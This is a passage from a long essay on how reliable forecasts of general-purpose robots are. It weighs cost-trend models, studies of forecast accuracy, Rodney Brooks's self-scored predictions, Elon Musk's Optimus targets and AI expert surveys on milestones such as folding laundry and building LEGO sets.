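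For 2030, the models of Meng and colleagues give lower costs for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. Solar panels are highly modular because factories make millions of identical copies, while nuclear plants are built one at a time. Humanoid robots are also made in factories, so their hardware may well follow the lower-cost pattern, but the costs of installing them, supervising them and keeping them from hurting anyone may not.

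### Forecasts with a date attached

The record is more confusing for forecasts that something will happen by a certain year, which is the form robot forecasts usually take. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues collected forecasts that gave a year for some technological event. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a 2006 forecast that robots would fold laundry in homes by 2026 would be successful if this happened between 2020 and 2032.

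By that standard, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The longer forecasts did much worse even though the allowed error, in years, grows with the horizon.

Fye and colleagues also compared methods and found that quantitative ones, such as trend extrapolation, were the most accurate about dates, while experts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are better for predicting when. This fits Kahneman and Klein's argument about feedback fairly well. But the expert and quantitative forecasts covered different questions. Analysts extrapolate trends where they have good data, which may also be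 where dates are easier to predict.

The paper also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early, and that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic machines did better than the rest. The researchers could not explain this difference. Carie Mullins, a co-author of the paper, also wrote a 2012 report from the same research programme for the US Department of Defense, so the paper and the report are best treated as one body of evidence rather than independent confirmation.

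Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army's research laboratory, reached a much more positive conclusion, that the overall accuracy of the forecasts they studied was "quite high". They took 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s and 2000, including an adventure novel by an intelligence officer, and ten senior Army scientists rated them.

The gap between "quite high" and 14% comes largely from differences in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, anywhere in the world by 2020, a system had passed its qualification tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They counted a technology that arrived fifteen years early as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues would have marked the forecast wrong. They also did not require wide use, because armies often wait for a war before buying. By this standard, a robot forecast would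 count as true if a single machine passed its tests, however few customers bought one.

The raters also had to decide what vague sentences meant. Kott and Perconti discarded the vaguest, such as "growing role of information", and removed the caveats from others, so that "possible if research goes well" became an unconditional prediction. Raters scored each forecast from 0 to 1. For the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six raters gave 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0, presumably because they had different machines in mind. When raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the raters who knew the field best. This is defensible, but it relies a good deal on two people's judgement. All the raters also worked for an army that was developing such technologies itself.

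Accuracy also differed sharply between information technologies and technologies meant to have physical effects. Kott and Perconti describe an older study with a similar split, in which Richard Albright reviewed forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. He judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, but less than half in every other field. A general-purpose robot needs both kinds of technology, so forecasts about its software may deserve more trust than forecasts about its mechanical parts.

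### Experts against simple rules

The best-known test of expert forecasting comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. They typically predicted whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts did little better than if they had given all three outcomes equal probability. Crude rules, such as assuming that the recent rate of change would continue, beat most of the experts, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than well-read people from other fields.

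Roboticists have an advantage over Tetlock's experts when predicting the result of the next experiment, but a much smaller one when predicting the year households will buy robots in large numbers.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 257 forecasts of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), of which 95 could be turned into a date. More than a third of those 95 placed human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The forecasts spanned several decades, so the expected date kept getting later.

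Forecasters may keep saying twenty years because it is close enough to be exciting and too far off to embarrass them. But a sincere forecaster who doesn't know how many ideas are missing might also keep saying twenty years, and the pattern fits both explanations. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. AI Impacts later found an error in the analysis behind that comparison, so it is weak evidence that expertise doesn't improve predictions. Like the Army's raters, Armstrong and Sotala had to turn loose statements into single years, which adds noise.

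### What carries over to robots

The trend models did well at forecasting the cost of products that already worked. The database of Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of price and production data, in a unit that kept its function throughout, which excluded any technology that never worked. The models can therefore describe how fast solar modules got cheaper after people began making them, but nobody in 1930 could have used them to predict when the first solar module would be made.

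Much of the disagreement about general-purpose robots is about whether and when they will gain a particular capability, such as cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen without help. Forecasters can't predict this from humanoid prices. A price series also needs a stable unit. A watt of solar capacity has meant the same thing for seventy years, but "one humanoid" might mean a machine that performs at trade fairs or one that can load a dishwasher. Forecasters can instead extrapolate a measure of capability, as they do with AI benchmark scores, but they then have to show that the test represents useful work.

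Even the cost of robots is hard to forecast with Wright's law, because the forecaster has to decide which production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning*, a paper on hydrogen-making cells, shows that different reasonable choices lead to substantially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts robot costs by 20%, and that companies have made 50,000 humanoids and then make 100,000 more. If only humanoids count, cumulative production has tripled and the cost should fall by about 30%. If the cost of motors and gearboxes depends on experience with all five million industrial robots now in operation, the 100,000 new machines add only 2% to the total and the cost should fall by less than 1%. Each assumption is defensible for some of the parts.

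Experts may be more useful here if forecasters ask them different questions. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a design was and how much it had to be customized for each customer, rather than forecast costs. The researchers converted the ratings into learning rates, using the record of older technologies with similar features. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. The check was retrospective and covered only three technologies. Still, the method uses experts for judgements they seem to be good at and takes the rate of change from historical data. A roboticist could similarly rate how hard it is to load a dishwasher compared with moving bins, without predicting the year a robot will do either.

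Such ratings would still not supply the date of a missing capability, and an honest forecast of that date has to be wide.

### Combining forecasts

If no method is clearly best, a forecaster can average several. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion and trend models side by side. In 2001, the marketing scholar J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 30 comparisons and found that an equally weighted average had errors about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical forecast in it, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%.

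An example with invented numbers shows why averaging helps. Three forecasters give the probability that a company will sell a robot that can clean an unfamiliar kitchen by 2032. A roboticist says 10%, someone working from past technologies says 30%, and an investor says 74%. The mean is 38%. If the robot arrives, the three have Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.07, which average 0.456, while the mean forecast scores 0.384. If it doesn't arrive, the individual scores average 0.216 and the mean forecast scores 0.144. The improvement is about 0.07 in both cases because it always equals the variance of the three forecasts. The mean will often score worse than the best forecaster, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

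Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that they all share. In the study by Meng and colleagues, the experts' and the models' medians were both mostly too high, so combining them would have given forecasts that were too high as well. Averaging helps when forecasters are wrong in different ways, which is a reason to include people who disagree about how to forecast, not just roboticists who have watched the same demonstrations.

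The arithmetic mean is not the only way to combine probabilities. Another is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root (for three forecasters):

10% → 0.111  
30% → 0.429  
74% → 2.846  
(0.111 × 0.429 × 2.846)^(1/3) ≈ 0.514

Odds of 0.514 correspond to a probability of 0.514/1.514, or 34%. The difference from 38% is small here, but it grows when a forecaster is nearly certain. If the investor said 99%, the mean would be 46% and the geometric mean of odds would give 63%. If the roboticist said 0%, the geometric method would give 0% whatever the others said. The method therefore suits forecasters who use extreme numbers carefully.

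In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of this method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several common ways of averaging. Their version also moves the combined forecast away from 50%, on the theory that forecasters who each hold different evidence would be more confident if they pooled it. Squaring the odds in the example would lower the forecast from 34% to 21%. This adjustment is hard to justify when the forecasters have all seen the same evidence, as people who follow robotics largely have.

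All of this assumes that the three are forecasting the same event. If the investor's 74% is for a laboratory demonstration and the roboticist's 10% is for a million robots in homes, 38% is not the probability of any single event.

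## The dated predictions of roboticists and robot makers

Rodney Brooks's forecasting record is easier to check than most roboticists'. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050.

Brooks attached a label to each date. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2040" means the event will have happened by 2040, and "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which form a window.

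Brooks explained in the original post that, when choosing his dates, he treated anything that nobody had demonstrated in a laboratory as a very long way off, and anything that existed only as a prototype as still a long way off. Only technologies that were already deployed at scale and needed mostly gradual improvement might arrive fairly soon. He also tested his reasoning on a past case, IPv6, the internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996. Using his heuristics, he would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2% and 20% of most kinds of traffic. So before he published his own dates, he had some evidence that they might be too early.

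### Four robots that have not arrived

Four of the 2018 predictions are about physical work that a general-purpose robot would have to do. Their dates are the same in the original post and the 2026 reviews, although one date for driverless taxis differs by a year without explanation.

Brooks expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, adding "I hope!" to the later date. In January 2026 he reported that progress on hands with fingers was very slow, while suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, both in laboratories and in practical use. In March 2025 he had predicted that robot dexterity would remain "pathetic" beyond 2036. If "dexterous" means anything close to human, the two predictions leave only about four years for such hands to arrive. But he also thinks that robot dexterity could improve "markedly"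 and still be pathetic, and he gives no measurement that would separate pathetic from adequate. In the same list, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be near people "without new types of mechanical systems". A safe walking humanoid would therefore refute this prediction only if its mechanical systems were not new.

Brooks next predicted a robot that can get around "just about any US home", including its steps, clutter and narrow pathways. He expected a lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In January he judged that no home robot had managed a cluttered house with even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe around children and able only to scramble about in a home, but his 2018 prediction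 didn't mention safety or usefulness. He also left out the stair-climbing carriers for robot vacuums that Dreame and Eufy showed at a Berlin trade fair in September 2025, although climbing stairs is only part of what the prediction requires. If Brooks has been wrong about any of the four robots, it is probably this one.

Brooks predicted that a robot able to give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would appear no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he scored this prediction as correct eighteen months before that date. He argued that nobody had yet shown a robot that could do even one of these tasks repeatedly. He also wrote that he had been far too optimistic in thinking that research funders would respond to ageing populations.

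The last of the four robots would carry a parcel from a vehicle into a house and put it down inside the front door. Brooks predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025 and deployed systems no earlier than 2028. He now doubts that anyone will deploy one this decade, and he scored this date early as well. He calls a 2019 film of a humanoid getting out of a van and delivering a package up three steps "humanoid robot theater". In 2018 he allowed as little as three years between demonstration and deployment, far less than the twenty or more he now considers normal for hardware.

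### Two meanings of "no earlier than"

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". That verdict is hard to reconcile with his scoring rule. He explained in an earlier scorecard that a prediction of "NET 2019" is accurate if the event did not happen in 2018 or before. Such a date can therefore be wrong only by being too pessimistic, when the event comes sooner.

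He also seems to use the dates as rough estimates of when things will happen. In the mid-2026 review he says that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger", because nobody has demonstrated the ability in a laboratory. Under his scoring rule, slow progress makes those dates less likely to be marked wrong. If they are rough estimates, his worry makes sense, but then he has been too optimistic about most of the four robots. He is aware of the problem. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he expects to tick them off as "having been not wrong".

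Brooks's four robot predictions contain eight dates, and seven of them are "no earlier than" dates. Only the 2040 date, for hands, can turn out wrong through lack of progress. Someone who knew nothing about robots and wrote "not before 2028" beside all four predictions in 2018 would have matched Brooks on every date he has scored so far.

Eight years without these robots are still evidence against some forecasts. Suppose that three people in 2018 gave one of the robots a 2%, 10% or 30% chance of arriving in any given year. The probabilities of eight years passing without it are:

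2% a year: 0.98⁸ = 85%  
10% a year: 0.90⁸ = 43%  
30% a year: 0.70⁸ = 6%

The wait therefore favours the 2% forecast over the 30% one by about 15 to 1, but over the 10% one by only 2 to 1. A yearly chance of 10% implies an average wait of 10 years, and 2% implies 50. Brooks's record is good evidence against people who expected these robots within a few years of 2018, but it barely helps to choose between average waits of 10 and 50 years, which is closer to the present dispute.

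A prediction that gives a range of dates is a harder test because the event can come too early or too late. Events have settled only one such range among Brooks's robotics and AI predictions. He expected the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and large language models took that role in 2023. The prediction was vague, though, and Brooks says he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year. He also expected conversational agents with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, which he now considers too optimistic.

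### Who checks the scores

Brooks scores his own predictions, and no thorough independent scoring seems to exist. Michael Hiltzik concluded in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) that they had "held up very well". Two years later he again reported Brooks's verdicts with approval but did not rescore the predictions. In the *Hacker News* thread on the January review, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and argued that the original predictions were clear enough.

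That complaint fits the exclusion of four-legged robots and, to a degree, "hemming and hawing", his category for hidden human help. He added the category in January 2025, seven years after making the predictions, and it lets him avoid recording a miss when the public thinks the technology has arrived. The distinction is real, but he should have set the condition in 2018. In 2026, however, he loosened a condition on driverless taxis in a way that made his prediction easier to refute.

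This category will probably matter more once companies deliver home robots in large numbers. Brooks defines it by help that companies never disclose, but 1X advertises its remote operators. It is still unsettled whether a disclosed operator counts against a robot, and Brooks should ideally decide this before 2030.

### Musk's dates for Optimus

Elon Musk's forecasts carry the opposite risk, because he promises results by a certain date. He announced Tesla's humanoid in August 2021, with a person in a skintight suit standing in for it, and promised a prototype for the next year. Fortune (2022) reported that the robot could go on sale as early as 2023. The prototype came on time. *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022) describes it walking slowly and awkwardly onto a stage, turning and waving.

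Later promises were about robots doing useful work and being built in large numbers. Morris (2024) recorded a target set in April 2024 and the one that replaced it three months later. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Optimus Plans Evaporated* (2025) covers Tesla's 2025 production goal, which the company reportedly dropped that summer.

| When Musk said it | What he promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one on stage in September 2022 |
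| April 2024 | Robots working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | No public evidence of factory work by then, and no deliveries |
| July 2024 | "Genuinely useful" robots inside Tesla in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | In January 2026 Musk said the robots were mainly learning and collecting data |
| Early 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, or at least several thousand | Outside estimates are below 500 |
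| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, with customer deliveries beginning around then | Not yet due |

The estimate of fewer than 500 comes from New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker* (2026). It is only a rough guide, because the publisher, which sells research on the humanoid market, doesn't explain how the robots were counted. The tracker also sorts Musk's statements from 2021 to 2025 into 11 promises and finds that he has kept only one, to show a prototype. This makes his record look slightly worse than it is, because five of the promises had no deadline. Of the six that did, he kept one and missed four, and the verdict on the last depends on what "genuinely useful" means. Musk's own description of the robots' work in January, reported in New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), suggests that they did not meet that standard.

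Musk has nearly always said the first sales were one or two years away. Between mid-2022 and October 2026, his predicted date moved from 2023 to the end of 2027, almost as fast as time passed. AI forecasters who kept predicting human-level AI in about twenty years showed the same pattern, but anyone can check Musk's dates within a year or two.

Adding a year to Musk's dates would have predicted fairly well how many robots Tesla made, but not what they could do. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. At 300 a week from August onwards, Tesla would build about 6,500 by the end of the year, meeting the 2025 target of several thousand robots one year late. But most of these robots go into testing, training and data collection.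 The ones in Tesla's factories work under supervision in tightly controlled areas, on tasks that engineers have programmed individually, which makes them much closer to ordinary industrial robots than to general-purpose ones.

Musk attached more caveats to his latest target. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that he warned investors of setbacks and said the robot's reliability and ability to handle new tasks still needed a lot of work. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* reports that he also said reaching the target rate would take at least a year, and that Tesla did not disclose its current output.

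His longer-term forecasts are far bolder. He told Chinese state television that there would be at least a billion humanoids within ten years, according to 凤凰网's *通用人形机器人，未来3年没戏？* (2026). Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that FEV Consulting, which advises robot makers, expects about one million at work in 2035. The two forecasts are for almost the same year but differ by a factor of a thousand.

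### Figure, 1X and Nvidia

Other company heads have made similar promises, though over less time. Brett Adcock, the founder of Figure, said in February 2025 that the company would start testing robots in homes that year, two years earlier than planned. He had recently claimed to see a path to shipping 100,000 robots within four years. Figure's trial in 30 homes followed in 2026. The forecast of 100,000 robots can still come true by early 2029, but the trial's 56% success rate doesn't support deployment on that scale.

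Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, said in March 2025 that his company would put its NEO robot into a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year. By October the company was only taking pre-orders, with the first deliveries due in 2026. Børnich trained as an engineer and has built robots for years, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain his early date.

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips and software that run many humanoids, though it does not make the robots itself. In March 2025 he said that factories would use humanoids widely in less than five years. In late 2025 he called the underlying technology "just around the corner", as Jacobs reports, and in January 2026 he gave his "This year" forecast for human ability. The deadline for the factory forecast is 2030. 2026 is nearly over, and no company has shown a robot with anything like the range of human physical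 skills. Because Huang never defined "human ability", he could still defend the January forecast by choosing one skill, such as running or dancing.

Brooks quotes the chief executive of another humanoid company as predicting that 10% of American households, or about 13 million, will have robots by 2030. Brooks objects that no technology has ever spread that fast, an argument that doesn't require any knowledge of robot hands.

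### Experts who expected robots too soon

Many roboticists are now sceptics, but leading experts of earlier generations were often very optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That implied general-purpose robots by 1985, which was badly wrong. In an essay in the same book, Simon was broadly right about which work would be hardest to automate. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that requires flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

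In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The machine would be able to grease a car, among other things. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so this forecast is weaker evidence than the one Simon published himself.

Hans Moravec, who had spent his career on mobile robots, based his prediction on the growth of computing power. In *Scientific American* in 1999, he compared that growth with the nervous systems of animals and predicted that by 2010 there would be human-sized mobile robots with the mental abilities of a lizard, able to do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the rubbish. Computing power kept growing rapidly, but these robots did not appear. Computing power is only one of the things such robots need. Moravec knew of the difficulty, having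 written in 1988 that perception and movement are harder for computers than adult-level reasoning.

Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation built the first industrial robots, later developed HelpMate, a robot that carried meals and medicines around hospitals. He argued for years that existing technology was good enough for a robot to care for elderly people at home, and that only money was lacking. Engelberger died in 2015, and more than a decade later Brooks still could not find a robot that reliably did even one of the physical tasks such care involves.

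These examples are famous partly because the predictions failed, so they can't show how common such optimism was. Some of the forecasters' colleagues surely expected slower progress, but few people quote a cautious forecast sixty years later. Still, the examples rule out the idea that expertise by itself makes people cautious.

Brooks was once optimistic about humanoids himself. His 2026 scorecard reproduces a slide from 1998, when his group at MIT was building them. He describes the slide as "pretty much the sales pitch that today's humanoid companies use". He expected people to feel naturally at ease with human-shaped robots and to work beside them. His company Rethink Robotics later sold factories thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies before it closed in 2018. One ran in Oregon for 35,236 hours, about four years of continuous work. Rethink shows that such machines can be durable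 products, though its robots did narrow factory jobs and the business failed.

### Doubts inside the industry

In December 2025 several professional robot builders publicly disagreed with the dates that company heads were giving. Many of them spoke at the Humanoids Summit in Mountain View, California, or to The Wall Street Journal around the same time. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared two-legged humanoids to Apple's Newton, a 1990s hand-held computer that failed commercially before smartphones succeeded with a similar idea. He gave no date. Taken as a forecast, his comparison suggests that good products are more than a decade away, but it relies on a single precedent.

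Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said that current robots could move boxes in controlled settings but were too unreliable for complex jobs such as a butler's. Nicolaus Radford of Persona AI asked the industry for realistic "adoption timelines" and also said that helping in the home was far beyond current robots. Max Goncharov of RemBrain thought that humanoids would end up doing only a small part of factory work.

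Their remarks are useful because engineers have to make the robots work after someone else has announced the date. But the remarks don't go entirely against the speakers' interests. Agility sells robots for warehouses and Persona is developing one for welding ships, so neither loses customers by saying that household robots are far off. Weave makes laundry-folding machines, and it gains if buyers stop waiting for a humanoid that does everything. Each speaker was fairly optimistic about his own company's niche. They all expect robots to do narrow industrial jobs well before general housework, but nobody can score their predictions because they give no years.

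Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, said that only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots pays for the machine. Much of the rest goes on installation and on protecting people from the robot. Lighter humanoids could avoid some of that expense, but only after their makers have shown that they are safe, so even if capable robots arrive early, companies may not adopt them quickly.

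### Whether role matters more than expertise

Almost every dated forecast here that has come due was too early, whether it came from an academic (Simon), a robot maker (Engelberger) or a car maker (Musk). Even Brooks thinks he was slightly too optimistic. This is weaker evidence of a general bias than it looks, because general-purpose robots don't exist yet, so any forecast of them whose date has passed must have been too early. A forecast of 2060 may turn out to be thirty years too late, but nobody can know that until the robots arrive, so the record can't show whether today's sceptics are too pessimistic.

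It is fairer to compare predictions from people who have similar knowledge but different roles. At Nvidia, Huang speaks for the company to investors and customers, while Deepu Talla runs the robotics work. Both have access to the same results, yet Talla is far more cautious. In 1998, when Brooks had a humanoid to promote, he sounded much like the founders he now criticises. By 2025 he had also gained 27 years of experience, so his change of role can't fully explain his change of view.

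AI forecasts show a similar pattern. AI Impacts reanalysed the predictions Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had used, and found that researchers working on human-level AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. Since both groups were experts, the difference probably came from the same kind of selection that favours optimists among founders.

A person's role therefore seems to be a better guide than their expertise to how early their date will be, at least among people now working in robotics. This is based on a few comparisons, and nobody appears to have collected robot forecasts systematically and sorted them by job. Commercial interest can't explain the older mistakes, since Simon and Minsky had no robot to sell. A forecaster who corrected only for what people stood to gain would have left their dates almost unchanged.

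## Surveys and forecasting panels on robot milestones

People remember the forecasts of Simon and Musk partly because they were bold. Survey researchers ask many people the same question in the same words and keep every answer, bold or not. The best-known series of AI surveys began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Further rounds followed in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions in the second round were identical to the originals.

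Few of these respondents specialise in robotics. The surveys drew respondents from general AI and machine learning conferences and journals, while many roboticists publish at their own conferences. This may not matter much for the broadest questions. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked when machines would match people at most work, and the median answer was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts. Grace and colleagues' respondents answered 2057 to a similar question.

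### Laundry, LEGO and a street race

Three of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey needed a robot. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve for each milestone they were shown, such as the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves for each milestone. The survey's forecast date for a milestone is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

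| Milestone | Respondents | 50% date | Situation in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 30 | Early 2022 | Apparently not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised hardware | 35 | Autumn 2024 | Apparently not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 28 | Spring 2028 | Met in substance in April 2026 |

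The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", which in the later rounds meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This is an even weaker condition than a laboratory demonstration, because nobody has to build the robot. It also makes the forecasts hard to refute, because a task that no laboratory has tried may still have been feasible.

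A lack of serious effort has become a less convincing explanation for the missed laundry forecast. Several well-funded companies have been trying for years to build robots that fold clothes, and none seems to have shown one that keeps up with a shop employee on ordinary mixed garments. Neither Figure's home trials nor NEO's press demonstration came close. The forecast date of early 2022 was too early by at least four years.

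The LEGO milestone is harder than it sounds because it covers any set, including those with thousands of parts. In 2025 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had two robot arms build small brick models together, but the arms used a tool designed for gripping the bricks, and the milestone excludes specialised hardware.

The street race had the opposite result. In April 2025 humanoids ran a half-marathon in Beijing for the first time, and six of the 21 starters finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, with handlers running beside it and changing its batteries. It averaged about 38 minutes per 5 km, which many joggers can beat. A year later, according to the organisers, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor steered itself round the course in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than any person has run the distance. It averaged just under 12 minutes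 per 5 km, compared with 12 minutes 49 seconds for Berihu Aregawi's 5 km road record, set in 2021.

Nobody has staged the exact race in the question, and in Beijing the robots ran on a separate track from the people. But the question was about feasibility, so it seems fair to count the milestone as met, about two years before the survey's date of spring 2028. Anyone who had watched the 2025 race would probably have thought that date optimistic.

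Two dates too early and one too late is about what a decent set of 50% dates should produce, and the misses are less damning than they look. Suppose that each milestone had the same chance of being met in every year, with the survey's date as the halfway point. The chance of still waiting after the 10.35 years since the survey would be:

Laundry: 0.5^(10.35/5.6) = 28%  
LEGO: 0.5^(10.35/8.4) = 43%

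If the two milestones were independent, there would be about a 12% chance that both were still unmet. The true figure is higher because better robot hands would help with both. Three milestones are too few to judge whether machine-learning researchers are good at forecasting robots.

The averaged curves also hide a lot of disagreement. If half the respondents were sure that a task would take five years and the rest were sure that it would take forty, the average would stay at 50% for the 35 years in between, and the survey's date could fall anywhere in that gap. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports an extreme case from a 2019 follow-up survey, in which one row of the LEGO results is based on only four people. The summary statistics imply that they put the 50% date 0, 10, 15 and 60 years away, which gives a median of 12.5 years.

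### What changed in the later rounds

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both the 2022 round, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 round, which had 2,778 and produced about 250 estimates per task. In 2023 the respondents expected 33 of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. Laundry, LEGO and the street race were among the 33, so all three had 50% dates no later than 2033.

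The later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that the researchers compared. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts on many questions moved earlier, but not for every physical task. Among people who had to name a year, the forecast for the race came about three and a half years closer, while those for laundry and LEGO hardly changed. ChatGPT was released between those two rounds, and it seems to have changed respondents' expectations about language much more than about manual tasks.

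The 2023 round added the physical task of wiring a new house, given only a one-sentence description and the information an electrician would get. This is much closer to general-purpose work than running a race or folding shirts, because every house is different and the job takes many kinds of movement in awkward places. It was one of six tasks that respondents expected to be more than ten years away, though they still expected it before 2047.

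### How much the wording matters

The surveys also asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both events would require general-purpose robots, because both include physical work such as plumbing. Anyone who expects one should expect the other at roughly the same time.

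| Round | Responses in the survey | All tasks, 50% date | All occupations, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The response rate was only 10%, and the researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

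The gap between the columns has always been at least 56 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why it is so large. One possible reason is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Another is that the people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have reminded them what makes real jobs hard to automate.

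The forecast dates also depend on how the survey asks for them. Half the respondents named the years by which an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 or 40–50 years. A consistent person would give the same probability curve either way. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking for probabilities has produced later dates in every round, including for narrow milestones. The researchers average the two because nobody knows which is more accurate, so another equally reasonable choice could have moved the published dates by years.

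A third estimate came from asking the same respondents how long they had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time. If 20% of the gap had closed in five years, for example, closing the rest at the same pace would take another 20. The median of these extrapolations was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far below the 93 years from the question about occupations.

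Forecasts in the 2016 survey varied greatly with where respondents had studied, but little with their seniority or citation counts. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to manage all tasks in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it to take 74. For the job of retail salesperson, the two groups' forecasts were 10 and 20 years. If greater knowledge of AI led people to a particular date, the most experienced researchers' forecasts should have differed more from everyone else's.

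### Experts on automating housework

In 2020 and 2021, Vili Lehdonvirta, Lulu Shi and colleagues from Oxford and Tokyo surveyed 65 AI experts, 29 in Britain and 36 in Japan, for *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023). The experts estimated what share of the time people spend on each of 17 kinds of housework and care could be automated within ten years.

The experts' average estimate was 39%, ranging from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping. The British experts averaged 42% and the Japanese 36%. Japanese men were notably pessimistic, which the researchers linked to the unequal division of housework in Japan. Since all the experts were assessing the same technology, these differences suggest that their forecasts reflected more than the technology itself.

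The forecast's ten-year period ends in 2030 or 2031. Robots are far from taking over two-fifths of housework today, but the forecast could come true without them. Ordering groceries online, for example, saves shopping time without a robot. But dishwashers already wash the dishes, so much of the remaining time goes on clearing, loading and putting away, and automating those tasks probably does require a robot with good hands.

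Measuring time saved is also generous to unreliable machines. Suppose a chore takes half an hour, a robot gets it right in 56% of attempts, and its owner spends five minutes checking each time and does the whole job again after a failure. The owner's average time is:

5 + 0.44 × 30 = 18.2 minutes

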